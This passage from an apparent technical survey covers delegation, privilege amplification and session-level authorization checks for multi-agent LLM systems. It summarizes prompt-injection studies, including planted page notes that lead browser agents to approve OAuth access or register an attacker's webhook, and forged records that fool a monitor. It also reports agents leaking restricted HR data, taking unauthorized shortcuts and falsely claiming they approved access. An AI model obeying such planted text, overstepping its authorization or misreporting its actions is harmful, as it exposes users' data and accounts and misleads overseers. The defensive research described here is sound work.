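Neither check detects an attacker who takes over the orchestrator, because the orchestrator passed on its authority legitimately, all the signatures are valid and nobody has revoked anything. Narrowing limits the damage, since a hijacked orchestrator cannot give the agents below it any right that it does not have. But it can still give them harmful tasks within the rights it can pass on.

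Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a model for this situation. ("ZTA" stands for zero trust architecture, an approach in which a system re-examines each request and does not assume that an approved participant remains safe.) They distinguish the rights that an agent received through delegation from the rights it may use at the moment. The rights it may use are the intersection of three sets:

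- the rights it received through the chain
- the rights that the policy allows, given the reported condition of the agent and of relevant agents above it
- the rights that remain available in its branch of the workflow, which an administrator's policy can restrict after an incident

In their example, a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, which receives the rights {read, write}. A monitoring system then reports that A's security has deteriorated. Under a policy where writing depends on A's condition but reading does not, C may now only read, although its unchanged token still lists both rights. If A recovers, C can regain the right to write, but it can never have more rights than it originally received.

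Reports also affect agents higher in the chain. If C reads malicious content and the monitor detects it, the policy can restrict what A and B do in that branch of the workflow without affecting their other tasks. In this respect, Khan and Syed's rule is closer to the history-based method than to stack inspection, but A and B lose rights only after a report, not just for using a less privileged agent.

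This would avoid many of the unnecessary refusals that the history-based method causes, but it would depend on the monitor. If planted text hijacks C and the monitor misses it, C's condition remains "normal" and no agent loses any rights. Khan and Syed leave detection outside their model. They specify that the system refuses a request if a required report is missing or out of date, so an attacker cannot gain access by silencing the monitor. But someone could silence the monitor to stop legitimate work.

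The model also cannot undo anything an agent did before the report arrived. Khan and Syed work through examples but report no experiments, so it is unknown how quickly a real system would react or how many false alarms it would have to handle.

### What a valid chain proves

A chain with valid signatures at every handoff proves who passed authority to whom. If each handoff also narrowed the token, the chain proves that the last agent has no more authority than anyone before it.

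A token does not always prove who is using the authority it grants. Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Jones and colleagues warn that if an authorization server does not verify who is asking for an exchange, a thief can trade one stolen token for others. AgentCap ties each token to a particular agent, and its gateway confirms that this agent is the one presenting it.

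A chain also does not prove why an agent made a call. An AgentCap token includes the purpose of the call, but Suresh and Gao note that the model itself supplies it. The policy engine can reject a purpose that is not on the approved list for that tool, but it cannot verify that the model gave its real purpose.

The chain also leaves out anyone who influenced the request without delegating authority. In AgentCap, agents can exchange messages even when neither has passed the other a token. These messages give the recipient no new rights, but they can change how it uses the rights it has. Text from tools can have the same effect. Surapani and colleagues point out that an email inbox is both a resource that needs protection and a source of text that may contain an attacker's instructions.

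Suppose the summarizer in the three-handoff example reads a stranger's email and includes its planted instruction in the summary. The mail assistant then sends the summary to the stranger. The chain for that call runs from the user to the orchestrator to the mail assistant. All the signatures are valid, nobody has revoked a token, and the user and both agents have the right to send mail. The email would therefore pass a check of every handoff.

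AgentCap could stop it with a separate check. An administrator can mark the recipient's address as a protected value, and the policy engine then refuses any call in which that value came only from untrusted content. This check needs a record of where the address came from, which the delegation chain does not contain.

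## Does privilege amplification come back?

A rule that checks every caller's rights can only take rights away, so it will eventually block something that should be allowed. The application in Oracle's example is not allowed to open font files, but its documents need fonts. Java and .NET therefore let trusted code have the runtime ignore its callers' limits, through `doPrivileged` in Java and `Assert` in .NET. Agents need a similar exception. For example, an HR agent that answers employees' questions about who is on leave may have to read records that most employees cannot see.

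### One author's checks

Abadi and Fournet call such amplifications dangerous. Grant raises and lowers the rights, but the programmer has to write the check that should come first. This check typically covers the values the caller passed in and whether the caller has some minimum set of rights.

If the programmer gets the check wrong, the runtime does not correct the mistake. Suppose the library procedure `CleanUp` enables its right to delete files so that applets can remove their own temporary files. The search then never reaches the applet, so only the file-name check that `CleanUp`'s programmer wrote protects the password file. That check has to handle every name a caller might pass, including one that starts in the temporary directory and then leads out of it. Stack inspection let most programmers ignore security, partly by making a few library authors responsible for all of it.

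### Ten years of Java exploits

Attackers found many ways around Java's checks. According to Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, Java was cybercriminals' leading route of attack in 2013 and 2014. Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) for *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016). They tested each one, discarded those that did not work and merged duplicates, which left 61. Of these, 56 escaped Java's restrictions completely, three disclosed information and two disrupted service.

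The study sorted the exploits by the weaknesses they used. One exploit could use several:

| Weakness | What it let the attacker do | Exploits (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted classes | Use internal library code that is off limits to untrusted programs | 32 |
| Class loading | Load code that the program had no right to load | 31 |
| Privileged class definition | Make Java treat the attacker's own code as trusted | 31 |
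| Reflection | Reach private parts of other code through Java's features for inspecting programs | 28 |
| Confused deputies | Route a call through trusted library code | 22 |
| Caller sensitivity | Benefit from procedures that look only at their immediate caller | 22 |
| Method handles | Reach private parts of other code through a second, similar feature | 21 |
| Serialization and type confusion | Tamper with stored objects, or pass off one kind of object as another | 9 |
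| Privileged code execution | Run code in a way that passes every permission check | 7 |

Explicit amplification accounts for only four exploits, all in the last row. In each, library code in IBM's version of Java enabled its own privileges and then ran something the attacker supplied. The other three exploits in that row got trusted code to run the attacker's instructions, such as a script, while none of the attacker's code was on the stack. An agent that follows planted text is in a similar position, because the text's author is never among the callers.

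The 22 confused deputies worked differently. Some procedures in Java's library looked only at the immediate caller, not the whole stack, and skipped a check if that caller was trusted. These procedures brought back the rule that had failed at Tymshare. An attacker only had to find a trusted class that would make the call. That class's author had not enabled any privilege and may not have known there was one to misuse.

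In nine of the exploits, a trusted class ran a procedure that its caller had chosen. The class seemed to allow only its own procedures, but for one type of procedure Java ignored the argument that set this limit. A reviewer who read only that class would probably have found nothing wrong.

Holzinger and colleagues conclude that explicit amplification seems easier to control than implicit amplification, though they call for more research. The counts support this only loosely because they do not show how many library procedures amplified rights in each way, which is needed to calculate a failure rate for either. More than half of the original sample, 52 of 87, also came from a single security company, whose interests may have shaped the mix.

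Another finding casts some doubt on capabilities, Hardy's preferred solution. Java protected its restricted classes much as a capability system would, since any program that obtained a reference to one could use it without a further check. Keeping those references away from untrusted code proved hard, so Holzinger and colleagues recommend ordinary permission checks instead. The number of restricted packages (groups of classes) grew from 4 in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in the version of Java 8 current in 2016.

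### A runtime with all its privileges

Abadi and Fournet noticed a larger amplification in the .NET runtime's calls to Windows. The runtime ran as a highly trusted application and, after doing its own permission checks, called Windows "with all its privileges". Windows had its own access controls, but they checked the runtime's rights, whichever program had made the request. If code inside .NET wrongly amplified its rights, Windows usually could not prevent the damage.

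Their remedy was to pass the program's current rights to Windows as a restricted token, which a process can narrow further but never widen. A process that needs more rights must request the work from another process. Amplification remains, because the second process then has to decide whether to use its rights for the first.

Many agents work much like the .NET runtime. Their software makes its own checks, then calls a database or mail system through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns about service accounts that several users share or that nobody owns, because an organization then cannot trace an action to whoever authorized it. The report recommends giving each agent its own identity and permissions instead of letting it borrow a user's credentials. This makes actions easier to trace, but the agent's account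 still amplifies the rights of any user who has fewer permissions than the agent.

Service accounts also reverse Java's default, which was to apply the callers' limits unless a programmer wrote a line to lift them. With a service account, the user's limits apply only if somebody writes code to enforce them.

Other steps in an agent system can have the same effect without looking like an exercise of privilege:

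| Step | Rights that count | Limits that the check ignores |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist agent reads a database through its own service account | The specialist's | Those of the employee who asked |
| A server issues a new token from an agent's configuration instead of narrowing the old token | Everything in the configuration | Those of the agents earlier in the chain |
| An agent presses an approval button while signed in as the user | The user's | Those of whoever wrote the page that suggested it |
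| A user answers "yes" when an agent asks whether to finish the setup | The user's | Those of whoever wrote the list of setup steps |

Two 2026 studies measured how often agents misuse such rights.

### An assistant, a specialist and a full record

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested the case in the first row of the table. An employee asks an assistant agent a legitimate planning question. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent in HR, finance or security. The specialist's tool returns the full record, including four fields the employee is not allowed to see. The specialist's answer then goes back through the assistant to the employee.

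The experiment has nine task instances, three in each department. It also has six settings that a designer could change. The main test used the following combination:

| Setting | Choice in the main test |
|---|---|
| Do the employee's identity and permissions travel with the request? | No |
| How should the specialist regard the assistant? | As a trusted colleague |
| Does the specialist's tool filter fields according to permissions? | No |
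| What is the specialist's goal? | A complete answer, not only what the requester needs to know |
| Are the restricted fields relevant to the question? | Yes |
| Can the specialist find out who is asking? | Yes, by sending a question back |

Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs, or 78 percent. The specialist disclosed it in 73 runs, and the assistant passed it on in all but three of those. The ten models came from seven companies, not including Anthropic or Google, and each model leaked the information in anywhere from one to all nine of its runs.

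Ma and colleagues ran only this combination and one repaired version. They report no separate leak rates for passing on the employee's permissions, for the trust framing or for field-level rules, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. By design, though, field-level rules work only if the employee's permissions are passed on with the request. If a request arrives without a verified requester, the tool has no permissions to apply and refuses the whole request.

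None of the 30 HR answers disclosed anyone's pay, but 21 disclosed performance ratings. The specialists seem to have withheld what they classified as private, which did not match the organization's list of restricted fields. Because the specialists often paraphrased, searching the output for the exact restricted values found only 32 of the 70 leaks.

No specialist asked what the employee was allowed to see. Specialists sent questions back in only six runs, always about business details and after reading the record. The replies included the employee's identity and permissions anyway, but no specialist used them to limit its answer. The tool was described only as sending a question to the other agent, so the specialists had little reason to expect information about permissions from it.

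A whole-stack rule would have stopped these leaks, because the employee had the right to see only public fields. It would also have stopped the specialist from reading a restricted field to answer a permissible question about something else. The repair that Ma and colleagues tested avoids this restriction by separating the right to read a record from the right to disclose it. Fournet and Gordon's library procedure similarly reads a file its caller may not open and returns only the operating system's version.

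In the repaired version, each request to the specialist must include the employee's identity, the record, the fields the employee may see and the question. Ordinary software fills in the first three from the session and the organization's policy, and rejects incomplete requests before the specialist runs. None of 20 new runs leaked a restricted field, but with so few runs, the true leak rate could still be as high as 16 percent.

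The retest used one model, which was not among the original ten, so the two rates are not a direct before-and-after comparison. The specialist now has an accurate list to follow, but it still reads the full record and decides what to leave out.

All 20 runs passed a usefulness test that required only that the answer contain a relevant keyword. In one finance run, the assistant failed three times to send a complete request, then answered from the public directory that the budget allocation was pending. That answer was safe but may have been less than the employee needed.

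### An agent that approves access

OAuth relies on an explicit act of amplification. A consent screen shows which application is requesting access, and the account holder presses a button to allow it. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested what happens when an agent is using the account holder's browser.

In the first scenario, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page says that an access review is holding up the work and suggests choosing the default positive option. The note links to a consent screen on another site, where an outside application is requesting access to the user's account. It does not tell the agent to ignore its task.

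In the second scenario, the user makes a vaguer request, asking the agent to "complete any pending setup tasks" in a guide. The guide contains an instruction to register an attacker's web address as a webhook, so that a service automatically sends notifications of account events to that address. Registering a webhook is the sort of job the user delegated, but the user didn't choose the address.

Without a defense, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the attacker's action in all 73 runs, 53 in the first scenario and 20 in the second. When Hossen replaced the planted note with a harmless one, no agent attempted the action in 92 runs, so the note was the cause. The agents completed the attacker's action even though the consent screen displayed a code containing the word "privileged" every time and, in ten of the 53 runs, a message asking the reader to review the request first.

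Hossen compared two defenses that apply the same policy. The first is an instruction telling the model that only the user's task can authorize an approval. With Claude Haiku 4.5, seven of ten attacks in the first scenario still succeeded. Only one of ten succeeded on another version of the pages, which labeled the planted note as untrusted and used standard OAuth wording. Testing only on the labeled pages would have made the instruction look like a strong defense.

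The second defense is a check by the service that receives the approval. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorizes, such as a particular application and account. It refuses any request that is not on the list. In all 70 attack runs, the agents tried to complete the attacker's action and the service refused. In all 73 runs where the user's task named the action, the action went through.

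The tests ran on Hossen's own server, which required no extra login before an approval. Each scenario in the main test used one planted note. A less direct note in small print worked in four of ten runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of ten with GPT-5.4. The perfect success rate therefore applies to a clear, prominent note and may not hold for other models or wordings.

### What would make amplification safe?

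Defenders of amplification can accept all of this and still argue that amplification is unavoidable, and that designers can make it safe if each use is explicit, narrow and logged, and if the decision to allow it is made outside the model. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Java's record somewhat supports making amplification explicit, since four exploits abused explicit amplification and more than 20 abused the implicit kind. But the consent screen was also explicit, and it failed in all 53 undefended runs. The difference may be that a Java programmer wrote `doPrivileged` into the code before any attacker supplied an argument, while the browser agent decided to press the button after reading the attacker's note. An explicit step therefore gives little protection if a model takes it under the influence of untrusted text.

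One test supports keeping the check narrow. In it, the user's task and the consent screen named the same application but different accounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access to the wrong account in all five runs, and the service refused each attempt because its list specified the account. A list that named only the application would have allowed all five. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and sent no request in eight runs. Hossen's check could have been narrower, because it did not compare the extent of the requested access with the user's task.

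Logs cannot prevent a bad amplification, but they can help people find and repair its cause. Ma and colleagues gave an auditing model the records of 100 runs from five experiments, and it identified all 44 in which the failure under study had occurred. After one repair, the system enforced a limit on compensation payments to each customer, but the audits showed that another agent could still use its own authority over small payments to approve a request that the finance agent had rejected. Each payment was within the limit, so only a record linking the two requests would reveal the earlier rejection.

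Such a log has to come from the software that carries out the action. In another of their experiments, a finance manager tentatively supported a discount that nobody had approved. Agents passed this along through summaries and customer records, and in 38 of 150 runs the final email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or even submitted it for approval. An enforcement point that relied on an agent's report of an approval would sometimes amplify rights for a request that nobody had approved.

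The evidence most strongly supports making the decision outside the model, so that a model can request an amplification but cannot grant one. Seven of ten attacks got through when the policy was an instruction to the model, but none of 70 did when the service checked the same policy. In the specialist experiment, models that could have asked about the employee's permissions never did, whereas the repaired system looked them up automatically.

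Whoever defines what a task authorizes then takes on the burden that once fell on the library's author. Hossen's software recognized only two forms of request and treated every other task as authorizing nothing. Software that handled ordinary requests would sometimes refuse actions the user wanted or allow actions the user did not want. The service must also have a way to identify sessions driven by an agent, and it must receive the list through a channel that no web page can influence.

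A vague request remains a problem even if the software works perfectly. If a user asks an agent to "complete any pending setup tasks", the check blocks the agent from registering an address from the guide, even if the address is legitimate. The user has to repeat the request and state the address. The software could instead ask the user to approve that specific address, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that people who review many requests start to approve them by reflex. It suggests limiting each reviewer's workload, handling low-risk and reversible actions automatically, and inserting known bad requests to see whether reviewers catch them.

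The user's approval can also come under the attacker's influence. In 49 of the 53 runs where the service blocked an attempt to approve access, the agent's final answer listed approving the request as a next step, usually in the planted note's own words. A user who followed this advice would approve the request personally, and the service would have no reason to refuse. In two other runs, the agent reported that it had approved the access, although the service had refused. Hossen therefore recommends that the service show the user its decision directly, and that designers treat an agent's summary as possibly containing text from the pages the agent read.

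## Does checking the whole session stop attacks that single-call checks miss?

The check in Hossen's experiment compared one approval with what the user's task authorized. In some attacks, every call would pass such a check. Suppose a user is allowed to read a confidential file and to email people outside the company. If the user's agent reads the file and then emails someone outside, each call is permitted, but together they leak the file.

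*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a check on the accumulated record can stop failures that single-call checks miss. An agent running Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Without a guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, through disclosures that were each permitted. A guard that compared every action with the user's declared purpose made no measurable difference (20 of 60). A guard that kept a running total, and refused once the total passed the limit, reduced the failures to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

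Agents can also exceed their authorization without an attacker. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks that each offer a permitted route and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. In one, an agent that only has to draft a follow-up email also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The six models that completed at least 90 percent of the tasks took a shortcut in 43 to 61 percent of runs. These rates do not estimate ordinary use, because the tasks were designed to tempt agents. For 86 percent of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without unauthorized actions.

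Two systems from 2026 check whole sessions from outside the model. One lists actions that must not occur together, and the other limits each call to the authority remaining after earlier calls.

### Prohibited combinations

Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, is a record of authority that the enforcement point keeps for one session. No agent can alter it. Each agent in the delegation lineage has a scope with four parts:

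S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take (such as "read" or "send outside"), and D the classes of data it may handle. X contains pairs of action types that must not both occur in the session. At each handoff, the system combines the delegating agent's scope with the scope of the receiving agent's role, an operation called the meet:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

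The first three parts can only shrink, as in ordinary attenuation. The receiving agent takes on the prohibitions from both sides, so these can only grow.

Suppose X contains the pair {read, send outside}:

| Action types already used | Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read a confidential file | Allow |
| {read} | Write a summary | Allow |
| {read, write} | Send the summary outside | **Refuse** |

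The policy blocks a pair of actions in either order, so an agent that had sent the email first could not have read the file afterwards. Deeds enforced the same kind of policy on Java programs. Splitting the two steps between sub-agents does not help an attacker, because the log covers the whole session.

Catching some leaks requires a rule that covers more than two actions. For example, an agent could read a document, write its contents somewhere else and then send them in an internal message. Banning internal messages after any read would stop much ordinary work, so Muruaga also supports rules that forbid ordered sequences of three or more action types. The system refuses any call that would complete a forbidden sequence, even if other actions came in between.

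Someone has to write Muruaga's lists of forbidden sequences, which contain three to seven pairs and two to eight longer sequences for each of the four sets of tasks in AgentDojo. *Sapien* (2026) instead uses policies that describe the permitted sequences. A call goes ahead only if the session so far, with that call added, could be the start of a permitted sequence. A policy that omits a legitimate sequence blocks that work, whereas an attack missing from Muruaga's lists gets through.

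### Budgets and the declared task

Each agent also has a budget with separate ceilings on delegation depth, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the mixing of domains, compute use and total potential damage, or "blast radius".

Every resource has a blast-radius score between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the effects are to undo and how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's illustration, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and an email to an outside address 0.78. By default, the ceiling falls by 30 percent at each handoff. If a user started with a ceiling of 0.8, the orchestrator would have 0.56 and its sub-agent 0.39. The orchestrator could then use the shared document but not send the outside email, and the sub-agent could do neither. Actions also use up the budget, and whatever the agents above a sub-agent have used counts against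 it.

Before the session begins, whoever starts it also declares the task's objective, the permitted resources and actions, and any resources that are off limits. In strict mode, the system refuses any action the declaration doesn't permit. In two milder modes, it allows such actions but logs or flags them.

The declaration can also lift the prohibition on a pair for the session, if it explicitly authorizes both halves. A user who asks an agent to read a report and send it to a client needs this exception. But it also helps an attacker who plants an instruction to send the report elsewhere, unless the declared resources are narrow enough to exclude the attacker's address. This is privilege amplification again, although someone outside the model approves it before the agent reads anything. The longer sequences have no such exception.

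### What the two theorems assume

Muruaga's first theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, is that the set of resources an agent can reach within its remaining budget never grows from one agent to the next. The proof goes one handoff at a time. A handoff can only remove resources and lower the ceiling, and the amount already spent carries over, so the remaining budget cannot increase. The theorem requires the scores to stay the same throughout the chain.

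The theorem allows the set to stay the same size, so how much a handoff reduces the possible damage depends on the configuration. It also compares each agent only with the one above it, so by itself it does not limit what several sub-agents of one orchestrator could do together.

The second theorem, Composition Soundness, states that no series of permitted actions can produce an outcome that the policy prohibits. The proof is short. If the outcome requires a listed pair of actions, one of them has to come second, and by then the first is in the log, so the system refuses. This depends on three assumptions:

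- Every prohibited outcome requires at least one pair of action types, and the list includes such a pair for each outcome.
- The system checks calls one at a time. Otherwise, two sub-agents could propose a read and a send at the same moment, and each check might finish before the other action entered the log.
- The list stays fixed during the session.

The main difficulty is making the list complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list used for the InjecAgent benchmark, the success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from 0 to 39.9 percent.

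### Attack calls inserted directly

Tests of agent defenses often mix two effects, since an attack can fail because the enforcement point blocked it or because the model ignored the planted text. Muruaga's main test removes the second possibility. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's call itself, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The test covered 609 combinations of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo, using Claude Haiku 4.5:

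| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it | Main reason for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration (sending out data or money) | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% | Prohibited combinations |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% | Declared task |
| Manipulation, such as adding a calendar event | 90.5% | 12.1% | Declared task |

Some attacks failed even without a defense because AgentDojo scores the final result, and the inserted call sometimes lacked information it needed.

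The results therefore do not depend on how easily a particular model is fooled. But the inserted attack always came at the same point and did not adapt to refusals. Muruaga separately designed 23 attacks that exploit full knowledge of the system, and all turned out as expected from the design. This includes one attack that succeeds, in which the attacker gets the agent to read a file in one session and send its contents in another, which starts with an empty log. Deeds saved its histories to disk to prevent this.

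Not all 3,154 test instances in the evaluation are separate attacks. The total includes 949 runs that measured whether agents could still do their work. These runs use the same AgentDojo tasks as the 609 combinations.

### A permitted action with the wrong contents

Eighteen of the 609 inserted attacks succeeded. Four deleted files because the list lacked the pair {read, delete}. In the other 14, the attacker used a type of call that the user's task also required. Twelve of these created a calendar event, and two changed a scheduled payment.

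In the office tasks, 30 percent of manipulation attacks still succeeded, because users often had legitimate reasons to create events. None succeeded in the travel tasks, where the attacker's actions did not overlap with the declared actions.

Blocking a whole category of action is easier than judging a call's contents because the system needs to know only the call's type, which an administrator can assign before the session. For example, the tool `send_email` sends email whatever the model has read. To judge the contents, the system must know which recipient, amount or date the user wanted. These details change with every task, and the agent may have to get the right value from a document it reads during the task.

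In the InjecAgent tests, Muruaga's system blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks, which combine two actions. But 60.4 percent of the 510 attacks that cause harm directly succeeded, because a single permitted call was enough. The system does not check contents, which Muruaga leaves to other defenses.

A category of risky actions can also be too broad to separate attacks from legitimate work. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through a monitor that required an earlier approval for every risky action. The recordings contained no approvals, because AgentDojo gives the user no turn to approve anything, so the monitor flagged risky actions regardless of what came before them. On the banking tasks, it flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of harmless runs, since moving money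 is part of both the attacks and the legitimate tasks.

### The cost in unfinished work

Muruaga measured the effect on ordinary work with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the system refused every high-impact action that needed human approval, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points. When a simulated person approved those actions, it fell by 8.6 points. The second figure doesn't include the time a real person would take or any mistakes they would make. The drop also varied by domain. With simulated approvals, completion fell from 73.0 to 60.0 percent on the Slack tasks but hardly changed on the travel tasks.

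The authorization check took a median of 0.05 milliseconds, and 99 percent of checks finished within 0.24 milliseconds. With other programs running on the same laptop, the 99th-percentile time rose to between 0.35 and 0.43 milliseconds. These times exclude the model and the network, but they are short enough that the check is not the slow part of an agent.

It is less clear whether stopping the attacks in AgentDojo requires a session log. Muruaga also ran Progent, which Kekatos and colleagues class among the systems whose rules mostly examine the current call. With handwritten policies, Progent did as well as Muruaga's system, whose rules cover combinations of calls. Both reduced successful attacks to zero, and users' tasks succeeded about equally often. However, the figures for Muruaga's system come from ordinary runs rather than inserted attack calls, so the model's own resistance may have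 contributed. Pandey and colleagues' test makes a stronger case for keeping a log, because no single disclosure in it was over the limit.

When a procedure is already written down, session rules can block forbidden tasks while barely reducing how many permitted ones an agent completes. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, turned customer-service procedures into rules such as "no refund before an approval". On their benchmark, an agent without the rules completed 91 percent of the permitted tasks and correctly avoided 32 percent of the forbidden ones. With the rules enforced outside the model, it completed 90 percent of the permitted tasks and avoided 98 percent of the forbidden ones. With the procedure in the prompt instead, it avoided 94 percent of the forbidden tasks but completed only 64 percent of the permitted ones. The benchmark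 supplied each procedure in a structured form, which many companies would first have to produce.

### Authority inherited from earlier calls

*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Runtime Authorization Consistency (RAC), that starts from what the user granted rather than from a list of prohibited combinations. In the paper's example, an assistant has standing access to Alice's calendar, email and messages, but she asks only for free meeting times. The assistant reads the calendar, then tries to search her email for background and send a message to reschedule a meeting. Ordinary access rules allow all of this, but RAC refuses the email search because Alice's grant covered only the calendar.

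RAC handles each proposed call in four steps:

1. **Reconstruct the call.** The enforcement point takes the user's identity from the session, the type of action from the tool's registered description and the resources from the call's arguments. It does not rely on the model's explanation.
2. **Find the accepted predecessor.** When a tool returns something that later calls may use, the enforcement point verifies and stores an anchor. This records which call produced the output, a fingerprint of its contents and the resources it came from. If a new call uses that output, the anchor identifies the earlier call it depends on. A blocked call leaves no anchor, so nothing can build on it.
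3. **Compare authority.** RAC looks up the authority that remained after the predecessor. It allows the new call only if the action, resources, purpose, delegation and other conditions all fall within that authority.
4. **Tighten.** After allowing the call, RAC calculates what later calls may inherit from it.

For resources, purposes and actions, the tightening rule is

new authority = inherited authority ∩ what this step's profile permits next

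The profile comes from the tool's description, the user's grant or a verified anchor. If none of them specifies narrower authority, the inherited authority stays the same. The user's grant is therefore a firm upper limit, but how much authority shrinks during a session depends on the profiles people have written.

### A test based on the system's own rules

Zhang and colleagues tested RAC on 1,248 synthetic workflows, of which 1,008 contained a violation. RAC missed none of the violations, while the best simpler method, which combined a list of approved tools with a record of the resources used so far, missed 509.

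The perfect score is weak evidence because the correct answers came from the same conditions that RAC checks, and the violations came from the same families of rules. A program that implements those rules correctly should get every answer right. The test can find programming errors, but not kinds of violations that the rules omit or legitimate actions that they wrongly forbid. The 509 misses also partly reflect the test's design, since the simpler method kept no record of purposes or conditions, and the number of misses depends on how many test cases involved them.

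A second, more informative test used 300 workflows planned from ordinary task descriptions by a language model given no information about RAC. Zhang and colleagues kept only the decisions whose correct answer followed from explicit facts. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 violations it reached, or 92.8 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for the best simpler method. No method refused a legitimate call. Most of RAC's misses involved earlier notes whose origin the replay had not fully recorded. Leaving out ambiguous cases probably made the test easier than real use, where an enforcement point has to decide those too.

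RAC also ran in front of a real MCP file server. In a replay of 29 steps, it stopped nine calls before they reached the server. Without it, five of the steps made unsafe changes to files. In one blocked workflow, the user had allowed the agent to read and summarize a project file, but the agent tried to write the result to a shared outgoing folder. The check took a median of 0.12 milliseconds and at most 0.38 milliseconds in 99 percent of cases.

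### One summary from two reports

Suppose an agent reads two reports in separate calls and then writes a summary of both. The summary has two predecessors, one for each report, but RAC's prototype accepts only one, so it refuses the summary even though the user authorized both reports. It would constantly refuse an orchestrator that combines the findings of several sub-agents for the same reason. The planner-generated test recorded no wrongful refusals, which suggests it contained few such cases.

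Intersecting the authority left after the two calls, as Abadi and Fournet do when threads join, would not be enough. If the authority left after one call covers only the first report, and that left after the other covers only the second, their intersection contains no reports. A workable rule would have to keep both reports available while applying the stricter of any other limits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAC needs an explicit merging rule that tracks each source separately, but they leave it to future work.

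### When the agent has only read something

Muruaga's log resembles the request histories in Deeds and in Schneider's security automata. RAC's inherited authority is closer to Abadi and Fournet's current rights, but those rights shrank whenever less trusted code ran, whatever that code did. Neither Muruaga's system nor RAC automatically reduces an agent's rights when it reads a stranger's text.

In the earlier example, a stranger's message tells an agent to email a summary to an outside address. In Muruaga's system, reading that message adds "read" to the log, just as reading a colleague's message would. If {read, send outside} is a prohibited pair, the system refuses the email the stranger requested, along with every other outside email in that session. It can still allow the summary to go to Priya, the user's colleague, but only if it can distinguish internal from external mail. Each tool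 has a single action type, so the company would need a separate tool for each.

If the message instead asks for a calendar event and the user's task allows such events, having read the message doesn't stop the agent from creating one. Muruaga describes the method as "a coarse-grained taint model", which roughly tracks where data may have gone. Prohibiting the pair {read, send outside} protects secrets better than it blocks a stranger's instructions. An administrator could make "read outside text" a separate action type and prohibit combining it with sending, deleting or paying. That would come close to the history-based method and bring back many of the same unnecessary refusals.

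*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes a design that removes a session's right to send mail outside the company as soon as the session reads confidential content, without waiting for an attempt to send. This looks much like a reduction in current rights, but it is triggered by how secret the text is rather than by how trustworthy its author is.

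In RAC, a permitted read leaves the agent's authority unchanged unless the tool's profile narrows it. RAC protects the agent by preventing text from adding authority, so an address that appears only in the body of a message is not a verified resource. If the company treats recipients as resources, RAC refuses the stranger's address even when the user has allowed the agent to write to Priya. But RAC would not stop a planted instruction that stays within the user's grant, such as one to delete a file that the agent may manage.

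RAC also tracks only the outputs that a call uses as inputs. If the stranger's message persuades the model to delete a file but supplies none of the call's inputs, the call's lineage doesn't include the message, whereas Abadi and Fournet's method would have taken the message into account.

Xiao and colleagues' rules for AgentDojo block a call with outside effects if its target appeared in a tool's output, was absent from the user's request and is not on a list of legitimate targets for the task. In recorded runs of 22 models, the rules reduced successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. The list came partly from the benchmark's record of what each task should do, which a real enforcement point would not have. About a fifth of the remaining attacks used tool calls with legitimate values, so there was no suspicious target for the rules to block.

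### A history that an attacker can write

A history check also needs a log that attackers cannot fill with false entries. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flags a bank transfer unless the payee has appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, the rule reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44 to 24 percent, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2 to 70.0 percent.

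They then planted one line, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker as a payee. The rule accepted the attacker in 94 percent of the runs it had previously flagged. The line made the monitor fail in those runs, regardless of whether it would also have misled the model.

The fix was to trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. RAC's anchors provide similar protection by tying each output to the call that produced it. Neither method helps if an attacker can change the account data itself, because a genuine lookup would then return a false payee.

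### Leaks that no single session reveals

Even a complete and accurate log of a session can fail to show some violations. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one session, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the user has a confidential interview at the same time and the assistant offers slot 11, although the same slots are free in both sessions. Each offer is acceptable by itself, and only comparing the two sessions shows that the assistant's choice may depend on why the user is busy.

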